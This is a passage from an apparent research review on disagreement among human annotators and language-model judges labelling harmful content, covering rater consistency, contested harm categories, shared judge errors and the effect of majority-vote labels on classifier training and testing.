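The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, however. One is about increasing reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other is about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average scores differ by 15 points, so many raters apparently thought one request was worse. If raters had only been wavering, the averages should have been about the same. The app prompts are stronger evidence of instability, because their averages are almost identical although more than a fifth of people scored them over 30 points apart. But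 this is only one pair of prompts, and some people may have had a consistent reason to trust "a security researcher" more than someone "studying penetration testing".

### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. If so, their ratings would make content look safer than more consistent raters think it is, and adding more raters of the same kind would not correct this.

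But this analysis compares each person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in the same person's ratings of random sets of prompts, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

A rater can have good reasons to score prompts on the same theme differently. Suppose a theme has five prompts about self-harm, two mild and three severe. A strict rater scores all five 90, while a lenient one scores the mild prompts 10 and the severe ones 90. Both might give the same scores a month later. Yet the lenient rater's scores vary much more within the theme, and their average is 58 instead of 90. The link between leniency and "inconsistency" could therefore come partly from how the ratio is calculated.

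The claim that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts is based on the same ratio. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio, drew panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, or 11.3% if the analysis covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Using only the less consistent half changed the label of 11. The published figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7% of 150.

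Excluding the less consistent half of the raters was bound to change some labels, because the more consistent half were also stricter and most of the prompts were borderline. These changes do not show that the excluded raters were wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding them would improve models trained on the ratings.

### Inattention or close calls

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that annotators gave inconsistent ratings because they weren't paying attention. They say the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and that inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content, whereas carelessness should affect everything. However, they give no figures for the attentive annotators, and some of their examples look like carelessness, such as a score of 91 for a chatbot that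 merely repeated the user's message.

Better evidence against inattention comes from outside harm labelling. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people faced the same six choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers discarded any session in which someone failed an attention check.

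On three easy choices, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested ones, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, so any two of a person's answers would match about 80% of the time. If carelessness were the cause, people should have slipped on the easy choices too. People also took longer to give an unusual answer than their usual one, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the contested choices. They were least consistent when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority.

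Lasting differences between people still explained most of the disagreement in the kidney study. One choice split people 53% to 47%, so two people would agree about half the time, far less often than one person agreed with themselves. The gap between these two rates was much wider than in the hate speech study, though making the same choice up to 20 times may have helped people settle on a rule.

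Judgments of chatbot answers also seem to be unstable when the choice is close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, chose the one they preferred overall, and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where their original preference had been slight.

### How many repeats are enough?

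To measure self-agreement, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. However, people may well remember a striking post after only 20 other items.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual consistency, but that is only enough to identify the least consistent annotators. If someone's true self-agreement is 75%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With the 500 repeats in the example, the margin of error for the project-wide average would be about 4 points.

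## Which kinds of harm stay contested?

Annotators agree most about harms that are explicit in the wording, such as swearing and drug references. They agree less about how serious an insult is. Content such as stereotypes and political opinions stays contested because annotators disagree about whether it is harmful at all.

As with harm and helpfulness, the fairest comparisons are between labels that the same people gave to the same material.

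### Adult content, scams and violent hate

In their study of one day on Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues also had three annotators check each of 300,000 of the 540,000 tweets for scams and adult content. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams across the eight languages. The averages were closer in the samples from four English-speaking countries, at 0.53 and 0.33. Adult content had the higher kappa in all 12 samples, so the gap does not come from one unusual team.

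Raw agreement was above 97% for both adult content and scams, because few tweets contain either. When a label is this rare, kappa is close to the chance that a second annotator will flag a tweet the first one flagged. That chance was about seven in ten for adult content and one in four for scams.

Annotators can usually identify sexual content from the text of a tweet, but whether a tweet is a scam depends on facts outside it. A tweet offering free concert tickets to the first 50 people who reply looks the same whether or not the tickets exist. Annotators may therefore agree that scams are harmful and still disagree about which tweets are scams.

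Two annotators then decided whether the hate in tweets with a majority label of "hate" was violent, meaning that it called for physical harm or made a direct threat. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.67 across languages and 0.49 across the four countries. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.71 for adult content, because the annotators saw only tweets that others had already called hateful. The values are also imprecise, because by the study's estimates only about one hateful tweet in 12 is violent. The English kappa of 0.66, from 114 tweets, therefore probably depends on about ten violent ones.

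Tonneau and colleagues expect moderators to make fewer errors on extreme hate because agreement is highest there. The 0.67 is weak support for this, since it measures how well annotators separate violent hate from other hate. They could do that well and still disagree about whether a post is hateful at all.

### Swearing, drugs and gangs in Punjabi songs

In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) cut Punjabi songs from YouTube into segments of about 30 seconds. Four native speakers independently labelled the same 158 segments, using the lyrics, sound and video. If they considered a segment toxic, they also chose one or more of eight categories and a severity level.

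| Label | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.84 |
| Drug references | 0.75 |
| Misogyny | 0.67 |
| Toxic at all | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.64 |
| Severity | 0.57 |
| Gang references | 0.50 |
| Casteism | 0.00 |

The annotators agreed more about profanity than about whether a segment was toxic. Violence has almost the same kappa as toxicity, probably because most toxic segments are also violent (76% in the full dataset).

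Gang references had a lower kappa than drug references, and rarity can't explain this, since drug references are rarer (5.6% of all segments, compared with 9.5%). Listeners usually recognise a drug's name, but they may need to know who a nickname belongs to before they can spot a gang reference. But if the shared segments were typical, only about nine of them mentioned drugs, so neither kappa is precise.

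The casteism figure shows how unstable kappa is for very rare categories. The formula gives its exact value, −0.0016, if one annotator marked one 30-second segment as casteist and nobody marked any other. If a second annotator had marked that same segment, kappa would have been 0.33. With three it would have been 0.67, and with all four it would have been 1. For religious insults, all four annotators gave every segment the same label, so kappa is undefined.

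The 0.57 for severity partly reflects agreement about toxicity, because the severity codes include "not applicable" for non-toxic segments. If the 158 segments had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, two annotators who both called a segment toxic chose the same level (mild, moderate or severe) about 74% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance. The kappa for severity alone is then also about 0.57, so these annotators judged the degree of harm almost as consistently as its presence.

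### Hateful or merely offensive?

Crowdworkers had more trouble agreeing on degrees of harm in HateXplain, where three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reanalysed the labels in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* and found that annotators split on 48.7% of the training posts. They also split on 950 test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) the only disagreement was between "hate speech" and "offensive".

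This is more than chance would produce. If annotators had labelled at random in roughly the dataset's proportions, only about a quarter of the splits would have been between those two labels. But on the other 545 posts, at least one person chose "normal", so annotators more often disagreed about whether a post was harmful at all.

Annotators split on 68% of posts that the majority labelled "offensive", 51% of those labelled "hate speech" and 36% of those labelled "normal". One would expect the most splits on "offensive" because it is the middle category, so an annotator who disagrees can choose either a milder or a more severe label.

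The words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted give some evidence about why they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues took posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive" and measured how much each pair's highlights overlapped, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical words). The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

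This suggests that annotators noticed the same things but applied different thresholds. It does not rule out carelessness, because even someone skimming a post would probably highlight the slur. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three annotators per post, they can't distinguish a different threshold from a mistake.

Two annotators who see the severity of every post identically can still disagree often if they use different thresholds. If one labels a post hate speech at 5 or above on a 0-to-10 scale, the other at 7 or above, and a fifth of the posts fall in between, their raw agreement will be 80%. Checking for a slur is easier because they only have to look for a word, and few posts are borderline.

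Annotators can separate degrees of harm better when the distinction depends on something visible in the text. The Twitter annotators separated violent from non-violent hate fairly well, probably because violent hate had to include an explicit threat or call for physical harm. HateXplain has no such marker to separate "hateful" from "offensive".

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the two labels with a graded scale, perhaps from 1 to 5, and predict that annotators would then disagree less at the boundary. A scale would at least show when two annotators' judgments were close. But in the survey about refugee tweets, alphas were as low for a six-point scale as for the yes/no questions, and ratings in PluriHarms varied most for prompts at middle to high levels of harm.

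### Stereotypes in videos and images

People can agree that something is sexist without agreeing on what kind of sexism it is. For *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), two teams of annotators labelled the text, audio and video of social media posts. In the first part of the dataset, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.72 and 0.85 for whether the material was sexist, but only between 0.51 and 0.64 for whether it contained a stereotype. Kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.58 for "inequality", the category for material that discussed or denied inequality between men and women.

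Agreement on objectification was the least consistent. One team had a kappa of 0.50 for audio and −0.01 for video, so these figures may depend on very few examples. A low kappa for a subtype can also reflect disagreement about whether the material was sexist at all, but this is a smaller concern here because agreement on that question was high.

For images, the largest source of ratings is DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pictures that AI systems made from users' prompts. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, in 30 groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Each picture received about 32 ratings of harmfulness on a five-point scale. Reliability was 0.24 overall, partly because the researchers had favoured pictures that earlier raters had disagreed about.

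That figure combines biased, sexually explicit and violent pictures, so it does not show which kind was most contested. A simulation in the same paper offers indirect evidence. The researchers repeatedly formed one panel of five ratings from a single group and another five from everyone else, then looked for pictures that one panel usually called unsafe and the other usually called safe. For Black, Latino and South Asian raters, there were 24 to 28 biased pictures per group that the group's panels usually called unsafe and the panels drawn from everyone else usually called safe.

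These counts are small, at about 5% to 6% of the 450 pictures in the bias category. That category also had more chances to produce a split, since there are only 300 explicit and 250 violent pictures. Some of the differences may also come from some groups rating more strictly. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how harmful they personally found a picture, Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters averaged 0.77.

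Ethnic differences were smaller when people guessed how harmful others would find a picture than when they rated the harm to themselves. The chance that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 57% for harm to themselves and 53% for harm to others. People from different groups may therefore have similar ideas of what usually causes offence, even when their own reactions differ.

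Among the harms that DIVE's raters noticed, trained raters and automated filters were also more likely to miss bias than explicit or violent content. The trained raters' majority vote and two filters all called 68% of the bias pictures safe, compared with 38% of the explicit ones and 35% of the violent ones. Their agreement with each other therefore partly reflected a shared leniency towards bias.

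Stereotypes can look much less contested if researchers leave out the doubtful cases. Two annotators agreed on 96% of images in *AnimalFarm*, but Chu and colleagues had based the text prompts on just 35 of 792 pictures from an online message board. They kept a picture only if two people both found it hateful and its visual scene carried the message, a rule that would often have excluded subtler caricatures.

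### Political and other sensitive questions

Annotators may agree that content is political and still disagree about whether it is harmful. In *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of German TikTok posts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political. For questions about intolerance, alpha stayed below Krippendorff's recommended values, even after the researchers revised the instructions and held repeated discussions. The researchers attribute this to implicit messages, since a picture and a caption can together suggest something that neither expresses alone. Alpha was also below the recommended values for questions about entertainment, so low agreement in this dataset was not limited to harm.

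An earlier Korean project studied sensitive questions from users who mean no harm. In *SQUARE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) had a language model write questions based on news headlines, along with acceptable and unacceptable answers. Three crowdworkers then judged each question and answer. Alpha was 0.45 for whether and why a question was sensitive, and 0.30 for whether an answer was acceptable.

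In one example, the question was whether the government should spend more to stimulate the economy. The answer argued that active fiscal policy is especially important in a downturn. One crowdworker called the answer acceptable, another called it unacceptable, and the third could not decide. This can happen even when everyone understands the answer, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should take a side on economic policy.

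All three crowdworkers chose the same category for 60% of questions that asked for a prediction, such as whether to invest in Samsung. The share was 44% for questions on divisive issues and 28% for questions about ethics. It was lowest, at 11%, for answers that were acceptable because they respected different opinions. For 40% of those answers, one of the three crowdworkers thought the answer was unacceptable. These shares are only a rough guide to which categories are hardest, because they are not corrected for chance and crowdworkers could choose several reasons for an answer.

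Agreement on answers also fell during the project, from an alpha of 0.51 to 0.28. After the first round, Lee and colleagues selected answers on which a classifier's predictions kept changing during training. They wanted answers that were hard for the classifier but not for people, yet the share on which all three people agreed fell from 68% to 46%. The overall alpha of 0.30 therefore partly reflects how they chose the answers.

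Political content may also be contested in DICES, but the published alphas are broken down by rater group rather than by topic. Aroyo and colleagues had experts sort the 350 conversations by subject and degree of harm. About 22% concerned race and 14% politics. The experts called more than 40% benign and divided the rest about evenly between "debatable", "moderate" and "extreme". Since all 104 raters judged every conversation, researchers could use these labels to calculate an alpha for each topic.

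### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Some content filters now have a separate label for contested cases. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba that labels prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label covers content whose harm may depend on context or be judged differently from one application to another.

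The researchers did not find these cases by looking for disagreement between people. They divided the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This made one classifier strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and wherever the two conflicted, the item became "controversial". (The report is inconsistent about which mix makes a classifier strict. It first finds that extra safe examples make a model more lenient, then describes the strict one as having been trained on them.)

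The label therefore marks items near a classifier's dividing line. Lee and colleagues found that people often disagreed about the answers on which their classifier was uncertain, so human disagreement and classifier uncertainty probably overlap. They are not the same, however, because a classifier may be uncertain about an unusual phrase that any reader would understand.

The "controversial" label does help accommodate different policies. A company can treat controversial items as unsafe for a strict filter or as safe for a lenient one. The table shows how this choice affects the largest Qwen3Guard model's F1, an accuracy score out of 100, on two sets of already-labeled prompts.

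| Test set | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |

No single threshold suits both datasets, because their creators set different boundaries between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team found that such conflicts are more pronounced for prompts than for answers. The team suggests that some policies block any risky request, while others allow borderline prompts and rely on the chatbot to answer safely. Two annotators could disagree about a prompt for the same reason, even if they would agree about every answer to it.

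### Three groups of harms

The table sorts harms by what people tend to disagree about. The examples are mild, and the last column shows how strong the evidence is for each placement.

| Group | Kind of harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People identify it reliably | Adult content | A tweet advertises a strip show | Fairly strong: 12 samples of tweets, although kappa was below 0.40 in Kenya and Nigeria |
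| | Profanity | "This damn printer has jammed again" | Limited: 158 song segments |
| | Drug references | A lyric describes sharing a joint | Limited: the same segments, few of them about drugs |
| They agree it is present but not how severe it is | Insults and abuse | A post calls everyone in the next town an idiot | Mixed: many HateXplain splits fit, but the song annotators agreed fairly well on severity |
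| They dispute whether it is harmful | Political content | A chatbot recommends more government spending | Moderate: Korean answers and German videos |
| | Stereotypes | A picture of "typical scientists" shows only white men | Moderate: sexism labels, with indirect support from DIVE |
| | Reclaimed slurs | A gay man invites friends to a film night "for us queers" | Weak: no separate agreement figures |
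| | Dual-use information | A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | Weak: indirect evidence |
| | Self-harm support | A chatbot comforts a lonely user but mentions no helpline | Weak: three psychiatrists |

Scams do not fit any of these groups because annotators disagree about facts, such as whether the concert tickets for sale exist, and can settle the disagreement without changing their values.

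The placement of reclaimed slurs is based on reasoning alone. The word is easy to spot, but whether it is an insult depends on who is speaking and to whom, and annotators often see a post without that information. They might all agree that a post contains a slur and still disagree about whether it is hateful.

Dual-use information has both harmless and harmful uses. A parent and someone planning a poisoning could ask the same question about cleaning products, so annotators have to guess the user's intent or decide how much risk to accept. Annotators in Berlin and Swanda's study had a low rate of unanimity on non-violent crime, but this is only indirect evidence of disagreement about dual-use information, because the category covers much more.

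For self-harm, the dispute is mainly about what counts as a good response. The three psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than on ADHD, and they had different ideas of good care.

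## Do language models used as raters agree with each other and with people?

Language models agree with each other about harm roughly as well as people do, with kappas mostly between 0.45 and 0.75. Their agreement with people is often in a similar range, but models that agree closely with each other can still disagree with people, because they can make the same mistakes.

### Three kinds of agreement

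A language-model judge receives a text and a description of what to look for, and returns a label. Judges are faster and cheaper than human annotators, so they now produce many safety labels. In *BabelSafe*, for example, five models labelled every item and people checked only a sample.

Researchers can measure agreement among models, among people, and between models and people. For example, if three models all call a joke about immigrants harmless and three people all call it hateful, each group is unanimous, but no model agrees with any person.

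*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and video, reports agreement among models, among people, and between the two. Five model judges answered yes/no questions, such as whether a response was harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76. Kappa was 0.84 among three people and 0.82 between the models' majority vote and the people's. The 0.82 slightly overstates the models' agreement with people, because majority votes are steadier than individual labels.

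In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On how well an answer did its task, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.474. A model's scores had a correlation of 0.418 with one person's scores and 0.519 with the average of all three people's scores, so the models look worse than people when compared with one person but better when compared with the average.

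In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models and three people rated the severity of safety problems in 80 examples, and the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. This can happen if the models are more consistent than individual people, but the sample is small. The table also includes *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), in which three models judged replies to users with signs of psychosis.

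| Source | What the raters judged | Among models | Models with people | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Yes/no safety questions | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.82 (majorities) | Kappa 0.84 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* | Replies to users with psychosis | Kappa 0.51–0.70 | Kappa 0.56–0.75 (human consensus) | – |
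| *Chain of Risk* | Severity of final answers, 1 to 5 | – | Correlation 0.820 | Correlation 0.780 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Task quality | Correlation 0.530 | Correlation 0.418 | Correlation 0.474 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Made-up information | Correlation 0.349 | Correlation 0.239 | Correlation 0.364 |

The most worrying result is in the last row, on made-up information. Models agreed with each other almost as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people only two-thirds as much.

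### Inferring a rater's policy

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models relabelled chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed with each other about 18% of the time, but that figure covers all subjects, not just drugs and weapons.

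To find out why raters disagree, the researchers infer each one's "policy" from their labels alone:

1. GPT-4o lists words and phrases relevant to safety in the texts. The researchers merge these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. It does not judge whether they are harmful.
3. A simple model learns to predict one rater's labels from these concepts. It treats a text as safe unless some concept, or combination of concepts, counts against it.

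The researchers can then compare the concepts that two raters seem to rely on. As a test, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy relied on. For most edited texts, the policy correctly predicted the rater's new label.

The paper gives the accuracy of the inferred policies as above 80%, but its results show 71% to 83% for the five models on BeaverTails. An error rate of about one label in five is as large as the disagreement the policies are supposed to explain.

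Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to the human ratings in DICES and found that some raters called a conversation unsafe because of the user's messages, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question. The researchers treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding, but it could also come from raters who think a chatbot should object to a hateful remark. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the labels alone.

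### Definitions built into the judge

Some judges disagree because their developers gave them different definitions of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared the ready-made judges LlamaGuard (from Meta), ShieldGemma (from Google) and WildGuard. They labelled the answers to harmful questions from five chatbots, which answered with and without documents to consult. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

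The judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers overall. With these shares, the kappas imply that pairs of judges disagreed on about 10% to 16% of answers, much like the models on BeaverTails. (The paper's four-way kappa of 0.56 includes a label for whether the answer was accurate, so it does not measure agreement on safety alone.)

The totals are similar, but the rates differ widely by subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15% and 16%. On chemical weapons, it flagged 33%, compared with 16% and 19%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so it has no separate policy on fraud. A researcher who used it to test for scams would conclude that the chatbots almost never gave unsafe answers.

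Researchers often don't define harm themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found that five developed their own definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model doing the evaluation, and 23 gave none. Some studies took more than one of these approaches. Some evaluators count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm. Only the first group would count an obviously absurd news story as harmful.

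Models given the same instructions can still disagree about which answers are unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same questions about chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most answers in areas such as financial advice unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice. The models agreed more on violence and crime, but most of those answers were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easier to judge.

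The researchers also translated the answers into five languages to test whether each model's labels changed. Cohere's Command-A labelled 98.7% of the advice and decision-making answers consistently across languages, but alpha was only 0.09 because the model rated nearly all of them safe.

### How well do models match people?

In 2024, the best models matched the average DICES rating better than a typical person did, but not as well as a small panel. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five models' ratings of the 350 conversations with the share of 112 annotators who called each one unsafe. GPT-4's yes/no ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with this share, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator and 0.72 for the average of three random annotators. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging about one and a half annotators would give the same correlation as GPT-4.

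GPT-4 also differed from people in consistent ways. It called 27 conversations safe that most annotators called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice, for example about a relationship. It called 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators called safe, and 15 of them involved either a neutral reply to a hateful user or a biased statement that annotators had not found harmful.

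Newer models seem to be better at estimating public opinion about harm. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women. That standard is fairly low, since the average of four yes/no labels has a standard error of 25 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. Letting models reason first could make the estimates worse, apparently because they applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

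Models did less well in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which asked them to choose the safer of two answers. Eleven models from 2023 and 2024 matched the human label on 62% to 71% of 2,303 pairs. The best model reached 78% on child sexual abuse material, but none reached 60% on self-harm.

Specialists agreed with each other on 97% of the pairs about child abuse, so the models were far behind people even in the category where they did best. The study gives no comparable human figure for self-harm, so people may have disagreed about those pairs too. Only 108 pairs were about self-harm, so each model's score on them has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. When two answers were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written one but the models were told to call it a tie, which probably lowered the match in every category.

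Recent model judges score higher on other tests. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual labels on 89.7% of 300 interactions for safety and 88.0% for helpfulness. These were yes/no judgments, which are probably easier than choosing between two similar answers. The researchers also re-examined the cases where the model and the manual labels disagreed, and may sometimes have come to agree with the model.

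*AICompanionBench* (2026) is a clearer case of model labels influencing human ones. One annotator labeled conversations with AI companions, and these first labels agreed with the models' labels at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised them while looking at the models' predictions, so the final labels can't independently test the models.

### How models come to share a mistake

Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and their developers then train them in similar ways to be helpful and avoid harm. If a harmless feature often appears in safe answers, many models may learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

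Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each chatbot answer with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology, which chatbots often give when they refuse a harmful request. The two should have tied because they contained the same harmful or harmless material. Nine of the 11 models favoured the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. Those nine came from four companies, so even a panel of them drawn from different companies would have agreed on the wrong answer.

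Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is wrong on 10%, even though the judges always agree.

Real judges are somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges in general and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The usual formula for the number of independent judges this is worth is

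*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. For ten judges, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Choosing more accurate models doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge were wrong in the same places. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training or something else, such as overly literal reading or unwritten conventions among the human raters.

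### Clearer rules and the two kinds of agreement

Detailed rules help models agree with each other. Berlin and Swanda gave three leading models the same long definitions as their human annotators. The annotators sometimes relied on intuition instead. The table shows how often three raters did not all agree about whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
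| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

Out of 392 conversations, the gap is about two for harassment, four for hate speech and 85 for non-violent crime. Only the non-violent crime gap is strong evidence that the models were more consistent.

Models also disagreed less about ordinary ChatGPT conversations when given long definitions instead of one-paragraph ones. The largest reduction was 57-fold, with GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreeing about harassing intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 under the one-paragraph definition and 0.4 under the long one. Part of the reduction is probably because the long definitions exclude cases such as insults aimed at a chatbot, so models flag fewer conversations and have fewer chances to disagree.

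Many of the remaining disagreements were over which rule applied. For example, one model might flag a conversation because it contained a slur, while another might apply the same document's exception for educational use.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer rules also bring models closer to people. In October 2026, they had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score texts with existing scoring guides. They split each guide into small criteria, found the ones the models disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other criteria. The rewriting used no human labels. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and tests beforehand, in their own records rather than an outside registry.

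The results come from three datasets: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and general chat (USR). None has safety labels, so the evidence about harm is indirect. The table gives the change from the original guide, with 95% confidence intervals. Agreement with people is on a different scale for each dataset.

| Dataset | Alpha among models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
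| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the rise in alpha on SummEval was statistically significant after correction for the nine planned comparisons. Alpha on SummEval was also 0.074 higher than in the control, so the gain came from rewriting the disputed criteria rather than from rewriting in general. Agreement with the human experts did not detectably change, although the interval is consistent with a small improvement.

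Han and Kim's plausible explanation is that when a criterion has two possible readings, an editor without human labels can't know which one the annotators used. For example, a guide might require medical answers to include "a suitable warning", and the models might disagree about whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" is enough. Rewriting the guide to accept that phrase would make the models agree with each other, but it would move them further from annotators who wanted a stronger warning.

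In Berlin and Swanda's project, by contrast, a person reviewed each proposed change to the rules. Han and Kim similarly recommend using disagreement between models to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to settle what those criteria mean.

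## What does disagreement do to the models trained and tested on these labels?

When annotators disagree, a model's measured accuracy depends partly on which few people labelled its test set, and the model can look better than its users would find it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared a toxicity classifier's decisions with the settled views of individual annotators instead of with majority votes. The classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing.

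### From a 3–2 vote to a certain label

If three of five annotators call a chatbot answer unsafe, a majority vote records it as "unsafe", exactly as if all five had agreed. Training normally penalises a classifier by −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the recorded label. This penalty shrinks as *p* approaches 100%, so training pushes *p* towards 100% even though two of the five annotators disagreed with the label.

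A different panel might have produced the opposite label. If 60% of the population would say "unsafe", a fresh panel of five reverses the label whenever two or fewer of its members say so:

- Nobody says "unsafe": 0.4⁵ = 0.010
- One person does: 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.077
- Two people do: 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.230

The total is 0.317, so about 32% of fresh panels would reverse the label. Even with 25 people per panel, about 15% would.

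The effect on training is milder than this one answer suggests, because a classifier learns from many similar items. Among answers that 60% of people consider unsafe, panels of five label about 68% "unsafe". A classifier that learned the general pattern would give such answers a probability near 68%, which overstates the majority's share but still reflects the disagreement. It would get close to 100% for an answer labelled "unsafe" only if it memorised individual labels.

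The effect on testing is harder to avoid. Even a classifier that always gives the population's majority answer would match the panel's label only 68% of the time on items where opinion is divided 60–40, and two in five users would disagree with each of those decisions. If a fifth of the test set consists of such items and everyone agrees about the rest, the classifier's expected accuracy is about 94%. A difference of a point or two between models near that level may reflect only chance in how the panels voted.

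In HateXplain, many annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model on the majority labels. It matched the majority label on 80.1% of the test posts where all three annotators agreed, but on only 57.9% of the others. Its overall accuracy of 69.1% hides this gap. Some of the gap would remain even for a classifier that always predicted the label most people would choose. If two-thirds of people would choose one label and a third would choose another, the majority of a split three-person panel matches the majority of the population only two-thirds of the time.

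Labels can also change with the choice of annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering out less consistent raters changed the labels of 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts.

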